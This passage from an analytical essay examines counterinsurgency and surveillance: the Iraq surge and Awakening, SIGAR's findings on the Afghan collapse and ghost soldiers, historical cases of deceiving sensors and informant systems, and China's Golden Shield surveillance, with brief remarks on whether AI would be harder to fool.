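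But more American troops also arrived in 2007, so it is hard to be sure how much of this was due to the money. Aid can also make violence worse. In the Philippines, Crost, Felter and Johnston (2014) compared towns just poor enough to qualify for an aid program with towns slightly too well off to qualify, and found more fighting in the towns that qualified. Insurgents apparently attacked the program because they expected it to win people over.

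Condra and Shapiro's *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) used geographically precise data on violence in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 and found that insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. The pattern varied with local politics. Attacks did not fall in Sunni areas after insurgents killed civilians, and they did not rise in mixed areas after coalition forces did.

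Anger and recruitment could explain the rise in attacks just as well as a loss of information. Shaver and Shapiro (2021) found that the coalition in Iraq received fewer tips after its forces killed civilians and more after insurgents did. This is the most direct evidence for the information explanation, although some tips were false and led to raids on the wrong people.

Mobile phones made informing safer, because a resident could call from home instead of being seen with a soldier. They also helped insurgents coordinate and set off bombs. Shapiro and Weidmann, in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), tracked the spread of Iraq's phone network from 2004 to 2009 and found that violence fell where coverage improved, both across whole districts and around new towers. Their data can't show whether violence fell because residents called in tips or because the Americans listened to insurgents'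 calls.

Phone coverage doesn't reduce violence everywhere. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) found that it was associated with more organized violence in Africa, where governments were usually much less able to intercept calls. In Afghanistan, the Taliban threatened phone companies into switching off towers at night, so the government lost phone tips and intercepted calls in areas it couldn't protect.

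### Why violence fell in Iraq

In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced the "surge", which sent about 30,000 more troops to Iraq and moved many of them out of large bases and into neighborhoods. Around the same time, Sunni tribes in Anbar province, west of Baghdad, were turning against al-Qaeda in Iraq in what became known as the Awakening. The Americans armed or paid many of the local men who joined and called them the Sons of Iraq. The task force's raids had already reached their full pace. All the figures in the table come from Shultz.

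| Time | Raids a month | Attacks a week across Iraq | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2004 | 18 | About 600 | Insurgency spreading |
| Late summer 2006 | 300 | More than 1,400 | Marines working with Anbar's tribes |
| Summer 2007 | 300 | Nearly 1,800 | Surge under way, Sons of Iraq growing |
| End of 2009 | 60 to 90 | Fewer than 200 | Americans handing over to Iraqi forces |

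The raids can't have been enough by themselves to reduce attacks, which kept rising for about a year after the task force reached 300 raids a month. McChrystal says his team commanders, who were judging their own work, could already sense at the end of 2006 that al-Qaeda in Iraq was "cracking". They may have been right. More troops on patrol meant more targets for insurgents, so attacks could rise while the group was weakening.

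*Secret Weapon*, a study published by the US government, gives much of the credit to the teams of soldiers and intelligence analysts behind the raids. It argues that they put the insurgents on the defensive, which gave other measures time to work. To test this, researchers would have to compare areas with many raids to similar areas with few, but most raid records are still secret.

Supporters of the surge credit its generals. Kagan and Kagan, in *The Patton of Counterinsurgency*, praise Raymond Odierno, who commanded day-to-day operations, for designing and carrying out the campaign. Frederick Kagan had helped persuade the White House to send the troops.

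*Testing the Surge* (2012), by Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro, draws on declassified records of attacks and interviews with 70 coalition participants. In most of the areas it examines, violence fell faster after the Sons of Iraq formed there. It estimates that without the Awakening, violence would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the surge ended. But Sunni tribes had tried to break with al-Qaeda in Iraq several times before 2007, and failed because too few Americans were nearby to protect them. The article concludes that both the surge and the Awakening were needed to reduce violence.

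Some analysts argue instead that violence fell because Sunnis and Shia had already driven each other out of mixed neighborhoods. This may explain some of the decline in Baghdad, but not the decline in Anbar, which was almost entirely Sunni. Attacks there fell from 450 a week in early January 2007 to fewer than 100 in July.

The Awakening also gave the Americans better information about al-Qaeda. Shultz estimates that more than 90,000 men joined the Sons of Iraq, three times the number of extra American troops. Many had been insurgents and could recognize al-Qaeda members on sight. Software that read captured phones in minutes would have made the raids faster, but it couldn't have persuaded these men to change sides.

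### How the Islamic State came back

Odierno said the campaign had reduced al-Qaeda in Iraq to an "irreducible minimum", at which it could still carry out occasional attacks. Even so, attacks were about as frequent at the end of 2009 as in January 2004, when the insurgency was already growing. In 2010 American and Iraqi forces killed or captured 26 more of the group's leaders, including the top two.

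What happened next depended mostly on Iraq's prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki. He replaced Sunni officers with loyal Shia ones and used American-trained special forces units against his political rivals. His government had planned to give the Sons of Iraq jobs in the security forces, but fewer than 10,000 got them. The last American troops left in December 2011.

Critics of President Obama say he gave up a victory by withdrawing American troops from Iraq. In early 2011 senior American officers wanted to keep between 20,000 and 24,000 troops there, but by August the proposal had fallen to 1,600, and the two governments never agreed on legal immunity for them. Obama's defenders say the surge had only given Iraq's leaders a chance to settle their differences, which they didn't take.

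Shultz sees some truth in both positions and thinks the United States should have stayed to mediate between the communities. Remaining troops could probably have kept raiding al-Qaeda in Iraq. It is less clear that those troops could have made Maliki share power, since he had begun removing Sunni commanders in 2009, when more than 100,000 American troops were still in the country.

The Sons of Iraq had taken great risks on the promise that the government would protect and employ them. When it didn't, al-Qaeda, which they had fought, began recruiting them. One former Awakening leader said in 2010 that members could stay with the government and risk their lives, or become double agents for al-Qaeda. He said many were choosing the second, and their knowledge let the group reach targets it couldn't reach before.

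The group, by then calling itself the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant, seized Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014, routing 30,000 soldiers and 30,000 federal police in six days.

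## Official inquiries into the fall of the Afghan Republic

Afghanistan's government fell completely in 2021, whereas Iraq's had survived the loss of Mosul in 2014. The Taliban captured 33 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces in ten days, starting on August 6, and President Ashraf Ghani fled on August 15 as they reached Kabul. The most detailed official account of the collapse comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which the US Congress created in 2008 to oversee spending there. SIGAR belonged to no government department and closed in January 2026.

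### Money, troops and time

Congress had appropriated about $144.7 billion to rebuild Afghanistan by mid-2021, according to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025). That is more than the Marshall Plan cost, adjusted for inflation. SIGAR identified at least $26 billion of this money as waste, a little under a fifth. The United States spent another $763 billion on fighting, and more than 2,450 American service members died.

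Nearly $90 billion went to the Afghan army, air force and police. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) describes how fast these forces grew. In 2006 American officials threatened to withhold funding unless the Afghan government expanded the police from 60,000 to 82,000. In 2007 the army cut its basic training from 14 weeks to 10. In 2009 the target size of the combined forces rose to 352,000.

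American troop numbers peaked at about 100,000 in 2011. Together with some 40,000 allied troops and 300,000 Afghan soldiers and police, that made about 15 per 1,000 inhabitants on paper, not far below the rule of thumb of 20.

The United States never settled how long its commitment would last. When President Obama announced the troop surge, he also gave the date when it would start to end. General David Petraeus, who then oversaw the war, told SIGAR that he learned of the date two days before the speech. SIGAR's August 2021 lessons report, *What We Need to Learn*, described reconstruction as 20 one-year efforts rather than one 20-year effort.

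### From the Doha agreement to Kabul

On February 29, 2020, in Doha, Qatar, the United States promised the Taliban to withdraw all its troops and contractors. The Taliban promised not to attack the United States or its allies, or let others do so from Afghanistan, and to begin talks with the Afghan government, which had no part in negotiating this agreement.

Washington then pressed Ghani to release 5,000 Taliban prisoners in exchange for 1,000 captives. General Sami Sadat, who later commanded the army in Helmand province, told SIGAR that most of those released were commanders and group leaders, so the exchange undid some of the work of earlier raids.

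American airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020. Almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the agreement, so the monthly average fell by about 86 percent, from about 620 in 2019 to roughly 85 after the agreement. Sadat said that 98 percent of the strikes stopped overnight, which is probably an exaggeration.

Parts of the agreement were secret, and Afghan commanders had to work out the new American rules from what happened in battle. According to Sadat, American aircraft would strike only fighters who were shooting within 150 meters of a checkpoint. Taliban fighters could therefore stop shooting and wait until the aircraft left to refuel.

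On April 14, 2021, President Biden announced that the remaining troops and contractors would leave by September 11. In May the Taliban overran six army bases in one northern province, and another 26 bases and outposts elsewhere surrendered after private negotiations. By late July the government had lost about half the country's districts. On August 1 Ghani presented a plan to turn the war around within six months.

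### An army that needed foreign mechanics

The Afghan forces were spread over hundreds, perhaps thousands, of small checkpoints. As the Taliban cut the roads, more of these checkpoints depended on helicopters to bring ammunition and food and to evacuate the wounded. The helicopters depended on foreign contractors, because in late 2020 Afghans did at most 40 percent of the maintenance on most types of aircraft.

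American policy increased this dependence. Afghan mechanics could do most of the maintenance on their Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters, and in 2017 American advisers expected them to do all of it within two years. But the United States was replacing the Mi-17s with more complex American Black Hawks, partly because of its dispute with Russia over Crimea. The change meant the air force would not be self-sufficient until 2030 at the earliest. Sadat said that 60 percent of the Black Hawks stopped flying within months of the contractors' departure.

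With fewer checkpoints, the government would have needed fewer helicopters. American officers urged it for years to combine checkpoints, but Afghan leaders feared that giving any up would look like giving up territory. Many checkpoints served to show that the government was present, even where it could no longer protect the men inside.

Former Afghan ministers and generals also told SIGAR that they didn't know what was in their own depots, because American-funded contractors ran the inventory software and units in the field kept paper records that nobody linked to it.

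### Soldiers who existed only on the payroll

In July 2021 Biden said that Afghanistan had nearly 300,000 soldiers and police. Commanders had long pocketed the pay of "ghost soldiers", who had deserted, died or never existed. Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister, claimed that at least 80 percent of the names on the payroll were ghosts.

| Force | On paper | Estimated real number | Who made the estimate |
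|---|---|---|---|
| All soldiers and police | About 300,000 | 40,000 to 50,000 | Payenda |
| All soldiers and police | About 300,000 | 50,000 to 100,000 | Atta Mohammad Noor, a militia leader and former governor |
| Local police, a village force | 17,000 | 6,000 | Masoud Andarabi, a former interior minister |
| Police defending Kandahar City | 14,000 | 700 | An Afghan official, through a journalist |

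None of these estimates comes from an independent count, and both Payenda and Noor had reasons to blame others for the defeat. But if Payenda is right, the country had only about one soldier or police officer for every 1,000 inhabitants.

The United States had tried to solve this problem with software. From 2016 it spent about $65 million on a system that combined personnel files, attendance and pay, and by mid-June 2021 officials had enrolled 97 percent of defense ministry personnel with biometric data such as fingerprints. Sadat called it "a perfect system" and said ghosts were no longer a concern in the army. A SIGAR audit of 175,195 records found 7,100 duplicate identity numbers and 1,009 invalid ones, which together made up less than 5 percent of the total.

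The audit does not show that 95 percent of the soldiers were real. Fingerprints can prove that a man existed when he enrolled, but not that he is still at his post. The system did not connect automatically to the biometric database, and commanders supplied the attendance figures. American officials checked some of these figures in person until the pandemic stopped their visits.

The police personnel figures meant little by then. On June 24 the system listed 111,850 police, with 96.5 percent present for duty. On August 14, the day before Kabul fell, it listed 112,924, with 93.5 percent present. By these figures, the number of police on duty fell by only about 2,400 while the Taliban took most of the country.

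AI could check such records against phone locations or satellite images, and it would probably have caught the false numbers. But many of the officials who would have had to act on the findings were profiting from those numbers. Ghani already had an office that collected reports from every province as events happened. But Payenda and other former officials say that aides filtered what reached him, and that ministers hid problems because he punished people for bad news.

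The Americans also assessed the Afghan forces badly. They changed their rating method five times during the surge, and the highest rating became "independent with advisors". Like the hamlet scores in Vietnam, the ratings did not measure whether anyone would keep fighting after the Americans left.

### Surrender by telephone

The Taliban took most districts and provinces through negotiated surrenders. They would surround an outpost, cut off its supplies, and then phone its commander or send village elders to offer safe passage and sometimes cash. In Laghman province, elders negotiated for ten days over seven outposts. At least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons and reached the government-held provincial center unharmed.

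The Taliban combined coercion with a believable promise of safety for those who surrendered, an assurance the United States had often failed to offer its own opponents. Each commander who got home safely made the next promise easier to trust. The promise later proved unreliable, when the Taliban had no more outposts to win over. Human Rights Watch found that 47 former members of the Afghan forces who had surrendered or been captured were killed or disappeared by the end of October 2021, and the United Nations reported 160 extrajudicial killings in the first ten months of Taliban rule.

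Suppose ten commanders hold the outposts along a road. One will surrender whatever the others do, another will surrender once one has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten will surrender, one after another. But if the second commander waits for two surrenders instead of one, only the first outpost falls. Small differences in how commanders judge their neighbors can therefore decide whether an army holds or collapses. This helps explain why American intelligence overestimated how long the collapse would take.

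The withdrawal lowered everyone's expectations at once. Soldiers had relied on American aircraft to protect them from large losses, and on the American presence to make sure the government paid them. Many had not been paid for months. The Taliban also spread a rumor that a secret part of the Doha agreement had already given them certain districts, which was hard to disprove because parts of the agreement really were secret.

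Even so, if Biden meant the whole army when he said that the Afghan military had collapsed "sometimes without trying to fight" (quoted in Task & Purpose), he exaggerated. A former deputy defense minister told the *Wall Street Journal* that 4,000 members of the Afghan forces died between July 1 and August 15. If the forces really had only about 50,000 members, 8 percent of them died in six weeks.

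### The databases left behind

American forces had collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs on a large scale, sometimes with a person's address, employer and tribe. The Afghan government ran its own biometric database and an electronic identity card system. Many Afghans feared that the Taliban would use these records to hunt former soldiers and officials, but much less such use has been documented than they feared.

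The US Department of Defense acknowledged leaving in Afghanistan nearly all of the 1,244 biometric identification systems it had given the Afghan forces. Nobody outside the country knew how many still worked. A department spokesperson said the American data was "not at risk of misuse", but this did not cover the Afghan government's databases. SIGAR received reports that the Taliban had tried to summon former employees to get into government servers containing biometric data. It could not establish whether anyone had wiped the networks first.

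The Taliban killed and arrested former soldiers, and in February 2022 they began searching houses. SIGAR's evidence does not connect any of these cases to a database. The Taliban had other ways to find people, since neighbors usually know who served in the army and rivals denounce one another.

The payroll would also have been a misleading list of who had served. Local police commanders had enrolled relatives and friends under different names, so anyone who trusted the records could have gone after people who never served. Whether or not such records are accurate, people whom a future occupier asks to enroll will have reason to wonder who will eventually hold their records.

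### The agreement or the state

Biden blamed Afghanistan's leaders, who he said "gave up and fled the country". Former Afghan officials mostly blame the Doha agreement, the withdrawal or Ghani. In its interim report, *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (May 2022), SIGAR called two presidents' decision to withdraw the "single most important factor" in the collapse, VOA reported. In the 2023 version, SIGAR wrote that the withdrawal had changed every later decision, but that the conditions for the collapse had developed long before.

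The case against the withdrawal rests largely on timing. Senior Afghan officials say their forces were retaking territory in 2019, and the decline followed the loss of American air support. American commanders had recommended keeping a few thousand troops. But Taliban leaders had threatened to resume attacks on Americans who stayed past May 1, 2021, so a small force might not have stayed as safe as American troops had been since the agreement.

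The Afghan state showed signs of weakness years before it fell. In 2014 General Joseph Dunford, the coalition commander, told the Senate that the Afghan forces would deteriorate once the coalition left and that "the only debate is the pace". In 2015 the Taliban captured the city of Kunduz and held it for 15 days, and an army corps in Helmand collapsed. A former interior minister told SIGAR that nobody wanted to die for President Ghani. Many Afghans were willing to defend their own villages but saw the government in Kabul as corrupt.

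A foreign army's departure doesn't always bring immediate collapse. The government the Soviets left behind when they withdrew from Afghanistan in 1989 lasted about three years. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield credits its survival to its leader, Mohammed Najibullah, but the Soviet Union also kept supplying him, and his government fell soon after that help ended.

The Republic probably fell in 2021 because the Americans withdrew, and it fell so fast because it was weak. Ghani's mistakes contributed to both the timing and the speed. He expected the Americans to stay, partly because members of Congress and other contacts in Washington encouraged that belief, and he had no workable plan for their departure.

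SIGAR's final report is more pessimistic about the whole project. Many of the former officials SIGAR interviewed thought that success might never have been possible with any strategy or amount of money. It warned against assuming that better technique can make up for "fundamental flaws in a mission's premise". The warning applies equally to better software and better training.

### What a government can learn from its own defeat

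SIGAR is most reliable on what the United States bought and recorded and when events happened, because it had years of audits and could compare different agencies' records. It is less reliable on causes, because it listed six short-term and eight long-term factors in the collapse of the Afghan forces without a way to measure how much each one mattered.

SIGAR's inquiry lacked several of the main witnesses. The Defense and State departments declined to review the interim report and denied SIGAR access to their staff. The Defense Department later disputed this, saying that it had answered written questions and offered further meetings. In April 2023, SIGAR told a House committee that the State Department was still refusing to hand over information (SIGAR 2023). SIGAR never saw the secret annexes to the Doha agreement. Ghani declined to answer its 22 questions about the collapse of the Afghan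 forces, and it did not interview the Taliban. Most of its Afghan witnesses were former officials explaining a defeat in which they had taken part.

SIGAR had a reputation to defend. Its acting head, Gene Aloise, told reporters that readers of its quarterly reports "could predict the future", according to Defense One (2025). SIGAR had warned for years about ghost soldiers and dependence on contractors, so its criticism was not all hindsight. But these warnings that the army was weak did not amount to a forecast that it would collapse in ten days.

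Other inquiries have their own biases. In 2024 the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee mainly blamed Biden for the withdrawal, while the committee's Democrats pointed to the agreement Trump had made. Germany's parliament also set up a committee of inquiry, and Sopko and Young (2023) presented SIGAR's account to it in *The Factors Leading to the Collapse of the Afghan Government*.

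A stronger test would check whether outposts with unpaid soldiers, cut roads or no air support surrendered sooner than their neighbors. It would need pay, supply and surrender records for each district, but the Taliban now hold whatever survives of the Afghan government's files.

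## Case reports of people deceiving the systems that watch them

The Afghan commanders who kept ghost soldiers on the payroll were deceiving an ally. People being watched by an enemy have even more reason to deceive, and there are detailed reports of them sending sensors false signals, changing their habits to stay out of sight, accusing personal rivals of being insurgents, and pretending to be calm while preparing an attack.

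### False signals on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

By 1966 Defense Secretary McNamara had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam. He asked a group of university scientists, the Jasons, whether a barrier could stop the North from sending men and supplies south. The United States kept one part of the barrier in use, a network of sensors called Igloo White along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads and paths that ran through southern Laos.

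Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) puts the number of sensors at about 20,000. Aircraft dropped them in strings of five or six. Some hung in the trees and picked up sound, while others stuck in the ground and picked up vibration. Circling planes relayed the signals to a center in Thailand, where two IBM computers matched them to maps of the trail. Analysts could then work out a convoy's direction and speed and send aircraft to meet it.

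Thunder, rain and even frogs could set off the vibration sensors, and the North Vietnamese caused more false alarms by driving animals along the trail. They also hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool another type of sensor, which detected people by their sweat and urine. Nalty (2005) is more cautious in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history. He writes that the North Vietnamese could destroy the sensors, avoid them or deceive them, "perhaps" by playing recorded truck noise. For this he cites postwar books by journalists, one of which relies on a North Vietnamese general with an obvious interest in making his men look clever. The North Vietnamese almost certainly tried to fool the sensors, but there is much less evidence of how often American aircraft bombed an empty road as a result.

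American officers at the time thought the sensors worked well. *Igloo White* (Caine 1970), an Air Force report, cites a study that found the sensors' truck counts "amazingly close" to what air controllers saw from their planes. The system lost 40 to 60 percent of its data at first, but only about 17 percent by early 1969. The study could compare the two counts only on roads the Americans were watching.

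The number of trucks destroyed is much more doubtful. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 in four dry seasons. When reconnaissance planes began photographing the sites of reported hits early the next morning, their photographs confirmed 7 of the first 103. Nalty suggests that crews may have reported the wrong coordinates, or that the North Vietnamese had already dragged the wrecks away. The Air Force did not lower its total. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 percent, though an Air Force historian, Eduard Mark, later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks the North imported. Fake signals may have added to the count, but pilots' optimism could have inflated it just as easily.

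### Driving at dusk

The North Vietnamese also learned when the Americans were not looking, and Nalty describes how convoys used the few hours between the day and night patrols. Fighter-bombers patrolled the trail by day and returned to base late in the afternoon, when their ground crews changed shifts. The slow gunships that hunted trucks at night had to wait for darkness, because antiaircraft gunners could see them against the evening sky.

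Workers also built canopies of vines, branches and potted plants over the roads. By January 1973 a truck could drive the length of the trail under cover, except at stream crossings. The evidence for the dusk convoys is better than that for recorded truck noise, because it comes from the American side and reflects badly on American scheduling.

In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, trucks and artillery that the Americans had not seen coming down the trail. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, investigated the failure and concluded that the sensors had worked, but that his colleagues had wrongly assumed they covered the whole road network. The sensors covered only the roads the Americans knew about. If the North Vietnamese moved traffic to an unknown road, the known ones looked quieter, and analysts could mistake this for a drop in supplies.

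### Accusing a rival

On January 24, 2002, US special forces raided compounds at Hazar Qadam, a village in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. *Situation Unclear About U.S. Raid on Afghan Compound* (Garamone, 2002) reports the Pentagon's account that the Americans and their Afghan partners came under fire, killed some of those shooting, detained 27 people and found a large store of weapons. Officials of Hamid Karzai's interim government said the dead might include Karzai's allies. The Americans released all 27 prisoners within two weeks, and Donald Rumsfeld later acknowledged that the people killed had not been Taliban or al-Qaeda.

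TIME's *How The U.S. Killed The Wrong Soldiers* reported that locals suspected warlords of tricking the Americans into killing their rivals. One suspect was Mohammed Younis, who ran one of the compounds and survived the raid. TIME also offered a simpler explanation, that the troops may have gone to the wrong place. Younis was friendly with senior Taliban, some of whom were believed to be hiding in nearby mountains. Karzai's brother, Ahmed Wali, called the raid "an Afghan mistake", but his family depended on American support and had good reason not to blame the Americans. The raid clearly hit the wrong people, but the suspicion that warlords tricked the Americans remains unproven.

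The timing made false accusations especially dangerous. According to The Nation's *How to Create an Afghan Blackwater*, the Taliban ceased to exist as a movement within a month of their military collapse, and many of their officials were trying to change sides. Suppose the Americans had been getting 20 honest and 20 malicious tips a month. If most Taliban then went home and honest tips fell to 2, the share of false tips would rise from half to ten in eleven, though the number of malicious tips stayed the same.

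Later reports contain similar accusations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sifting intelligence tips from vendettas in Afghanistan* describes a car dealer in Khost province whom the Americans suspected of involvement in a bombing. He was fighting local officials in court over land, and some of those officials worked closely with US forces. A neighbor said the Marines had been duped, but the neighbor came from the same village and may have sided with the dealer in the dispute.

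In August 2008 a raid on a village in western Afghanistan killed up to 90 civilians according to the UN, and five according to NATO. Asia-Plus' *Afghans say deadly US raid based misleading tip* (2008) reports that Afghan officials said a rival clan had supplied misleading information. After another raid killed five members of a family near Gardez in 2010, the head of the family demanded that the Americans hand over "the spy who gave the false information", according to Inter Press Service. The Americans may not have known whether their informant had lied or made a mistake.

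Fewer foreign troops can make the problem worse. By 2017 most American troops had left, and security in Uruzgan often depended on local strongmen. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Anatomy of a US airstrike* (2017) examined whether these men were steering American air strikes, fifteen years after the raid at Hazar Qadam.

### Two names in Takhar

A similar mistake can happen without anyone lying. On September 2, 2010, during a parliamentary election campaign, an American air strike hit a convoy in Takhar, in northern Afghanistan, and killed about ten people. The NATO-led coalition said it had killed Muhammad Amin, a senior Taliban official who also used the name Zabet Amanullah.

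Clark concluded in *The Takhar attack* that Amanullah and Amin were two different men. Amanullah was a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001 and was living openly in Kabul. The Americans had been tracking a phone and had come to believe its user was Amin under a false name. Michael Semple, a researcher who knew the Taliban well, later found Amin alive in Pakistan and interviewed him, but the coalition stood by its account.

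Clark's version is more convincing, because Amanullah's relatives and colleagues could describe his life in detail and Amin was alive to speak for himself. The coalition kept its evidence secret, so outsiders can't check whether it had something stronger. The courts did not settle the matter either. According to the Afghanistan Analysts Network, which published Clark's report, a London judge refused to let a related case go to judicial review.

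### Hamas keeps quiet

On October 7, 2023, Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel across one of the most closely watched borders in the world. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. In early 2025, the Israeli army and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published findings on their own failures.

After an 11-day war in May 2021, Israeli officials believed that Hamas had suffered heavy losses and didn't want another major fight. Hamas stayed out when Israel struck Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. The army's inquiry found that Hamas "systematically employed deception tactics" to reinforce the officials' belief, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). Zitun adds in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel* that the Hamas leader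 Yahya Sinwar thought the attack would succeed only as a total surprise.

But the Israelis also had accurate information. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* reports that military intelligence obtained Hamas's attack plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", in 2022 and dismissed it as unrealistic. The Israelis trusted Hamas's calm partly because it fitted what they already believed and what their policy required. According to Ynet, Israel was allowing Qatari money into Gaza to preserve the status quo. The army also found that its researchers and intelligence collectors knew less than they once had about Hamas's language, religion and culture.

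In these inquiries, the army and the Shin Bet were investigating themselves, and they had a reason to emphasize Hamas's deception, since being fooled by a cunning enemy is less embarrassing than ignoring a plan already on file. The Shin Bet also blamed the government's policy of buying calm, and the prime minister's office replied that the Shin Bet chief should have woken Benjamin Netanyahu on the night of the attack (Michigan Public, 2025). The agencies' admission about the plan is believable because it embarrasses them. It is harder to establish how much of the calm Hamas staged, because Hamas would have looked much the same if it hadn't yet decided when to attack.

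### What the watchers used as a substitute

In each case the watchers could not observe what they wanted to know, so they acted on something that usually went with it.

| Case | What the watchers wanted to know | What they used instead | How it misled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho Chi Minh Trail, sensors | Where the supplies were | Sounds and vibrations near known roads | The North Vietnamese made false signals and used other roads |
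| Ho Chi Minh Trail, patrols | When trucks were moving | What aircraft saw on patrol | Convoys moved between patrols |
| Uruzgan, 2002 | Who belonged to the Taliban | Probably what local allies told them | Rivals may have lied |
| Takhar, 2010 | Where Muhammad Amin was | A phone | Clark found that another man was using it |
| Gaza, 2021–2023 | Whether Hamas would attack | Whether Hamas was quiet | Hamas stayed quiet while it prepared |

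A substitute works until the people being watched learn what it is and can control it. Suppose Israeli analysts had put the chance that Hamas was planning a major attack at 20 percent, and expected Hamas to stay quiet 90 percent of the time if it was deterred but only 30 percent of the time if it was planning an attack. Quiet would then lower their estimate to about 8 percent. But if Hamas knew they were looking for quiet, and stayed quiet 90 percent of the time while planning an attack, quiet would be equally likely either way. The estimate should then stay at 20 percent, and analysts who lowered it would feel safer for no reason.

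People can learn which substitute a system uses by noticing who gets bombed or arrested, so a ruler can't use the system for long and keep it entirely secret. A substitute is harder to exploit if faking it requires a sacrifice. Anyone can give a false name, but to deceive Israel, Hamas had to stand aside while Israel attacked another Palestinian group. Hamas did so because it thought surprise was worth it.

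In Vietnam, by contrast, advisers may have inflated the scores of the hamlets they were responsible for. A government can discipline its own officers or reward them for honesty, but it has much less influence over people who want it to fail.

### Attempts that left no record

Failed deceptions rarely reach a case report, so the reports can't show how often deception works. Suppose Afghans gave American forces 1,000 false tips, and officers rejected 950. The other 50 led to raids, and journalists wrote about ten. A reader who knew only the news reports would think false tips always worked. The officers who rejected the 950 had no reason to publicize them, and may not have known which ones were malicious. The most successful deceptions can also be missing, because nobody discovered them.

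Some failed attempts to tamper with sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail are known because microphones recorded them. The Air Force played a Senate committee a tape of a work crew chopping down a tree to get at a sensor, then screaming as the tree fell on them. A few tapes like this can't show how often such attempts failed, because the Air Force chose which ones to play.

### Whether AI would be harder to fool

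Software can compare many sources at once, which makes a single false signal easier to catch. In a simple version of this, Igloo White technicians could switch on the microphone in one type of sensor when it picked up vibrations, and listen for trucks. In a 1971 test, detectors of engine ignitions agreed with the other sensors about 80 percent of the time, although lightning sometimes set them off. Modern software could also compare satellite images, phone records and payments.

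The benefit depends on the sources being independent. If each of three sources is wrong 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, all three will be wrong together once in 1,000 cases. If all three make the same mistake in 5 percent of cases, they will be wrong together at least 50 times in 1,000. In Takhar, more data about the phone's movements and contacts would have described Amanullah, and could have made the analysts surer that they had found Amin unless someone also checked where Amin was.

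Automation can also spread an error before anyone notices it. Suppose officers carry out three rounds of raids in a night, as the American task force in Iraq did. If the first name is false and every raid produces two more names that the officers act on, they will have raided seven households by morning because of one lie. A program that raises the risk scores of everyone connected to a suspect could spread false suspicion to thousands of people, and the high scores around him would then seem to confirm the accusation.

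Computer scientists have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make an AI system misidentify what is in it, even when a person would notice nothing odd.

The Israeli findings of 2025 are a warning about relying on machines, though they aren't a direct test of AI. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists "overreliance on technological surveillance" and a lack of critical internal review among them. Software might have kept reminding analysts of "Jericho Wall" and compared it with Hamas's training. But software trained on Hamas's past behavior would have had data from many quiet months and no invasion on that scale, so it could easily have made the same mistake as the officers.

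To find out how easy its system is to fool, a security service could have its own staff submit false tips and signals, then count how many lead to a recommended raid or strike. This would also measure how often deception fails, which the historical cases can't.

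## Statistical studies of surveillance inside authoritarian states

Governments that watch their own people leave records of arrests, police budgets, software contracts and informers. Several researchers have used these records to estimate what surveillance achieves. As with the bombing of hamlets in Vietnam, simple comparisons between places can mislead, because governments put cameras where they expect trouble.

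### The dictator's information problem

People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a dictator who frightens his opponents also makes them harder to identify. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, calls this a vertical information problem. Citizens have a horizontal information problem, because they can't tell how many others share their views and would join a protest.

Xu argues that a ruler who can't identify the few determined opponents spends money to keep everyone else content. Suppose a county has 1,000 discontented people, 100 of whom would organize a protest. Welfare that satisfies the other 900 costs 10 million yuan, and each arrest costs 20,000. If the police can't tell who the 100 are, they have to arrest all 1,000, which costs 20 million, so welfare is cheaper. If surveillance narrows the list to 200, the arrests cost 4 million, less than welfare. Better surveillance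 should therefore lead to more arrests and less welfare.

### Arrests and welfare in China

In 1998 China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. By 2005 its first phase had connected population databases, internet monitoring tools and identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. An official in Sichuan told Xu that the system alerted the local police when a blacklisted petitioner, someone who takes complaints to higher authorities, bought a ticket to Beijing. The police then sent officers to stop him.

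Xu compared how spending changed over the same years in counties with and without the system, using data on about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Counties with the system spent 3.6 to 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical model. Their spending on welfare and agriculture rose less than in other counties. This shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, so that spending alone doesn't explain it.

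The project's second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Using a US congressional commission's database of Chinese political prisoners, Xu found about 0.1 more political detentions a year in each pilot county than in other counties. That nearly doubled the average of 0.13, but it amounts to about one more detention per county every ten years. The gap had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide, but he can't tell which from his data.

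The spending result is weakest in how Xu identified the counties with a finished system. He used a list of about 40 prefectures (the level of government above counties) that the ministry praised in 2006 for completing it. Well-run police departments might have won both the praise and bigger budgets without any new technology. Spending in the two groups of counties followed similar paths before 2006, which is reassuring, but the data cover only two years after that. The prisoner database also misses cases that human rights groups never heard about.

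Even if all the estimates are right, they measure what local governments did, not whether people became more obedient. They also show no savings on enforcement, since the counties with better surveillance spent more on police and saved only on welfare.

### Facial recognition and later protest

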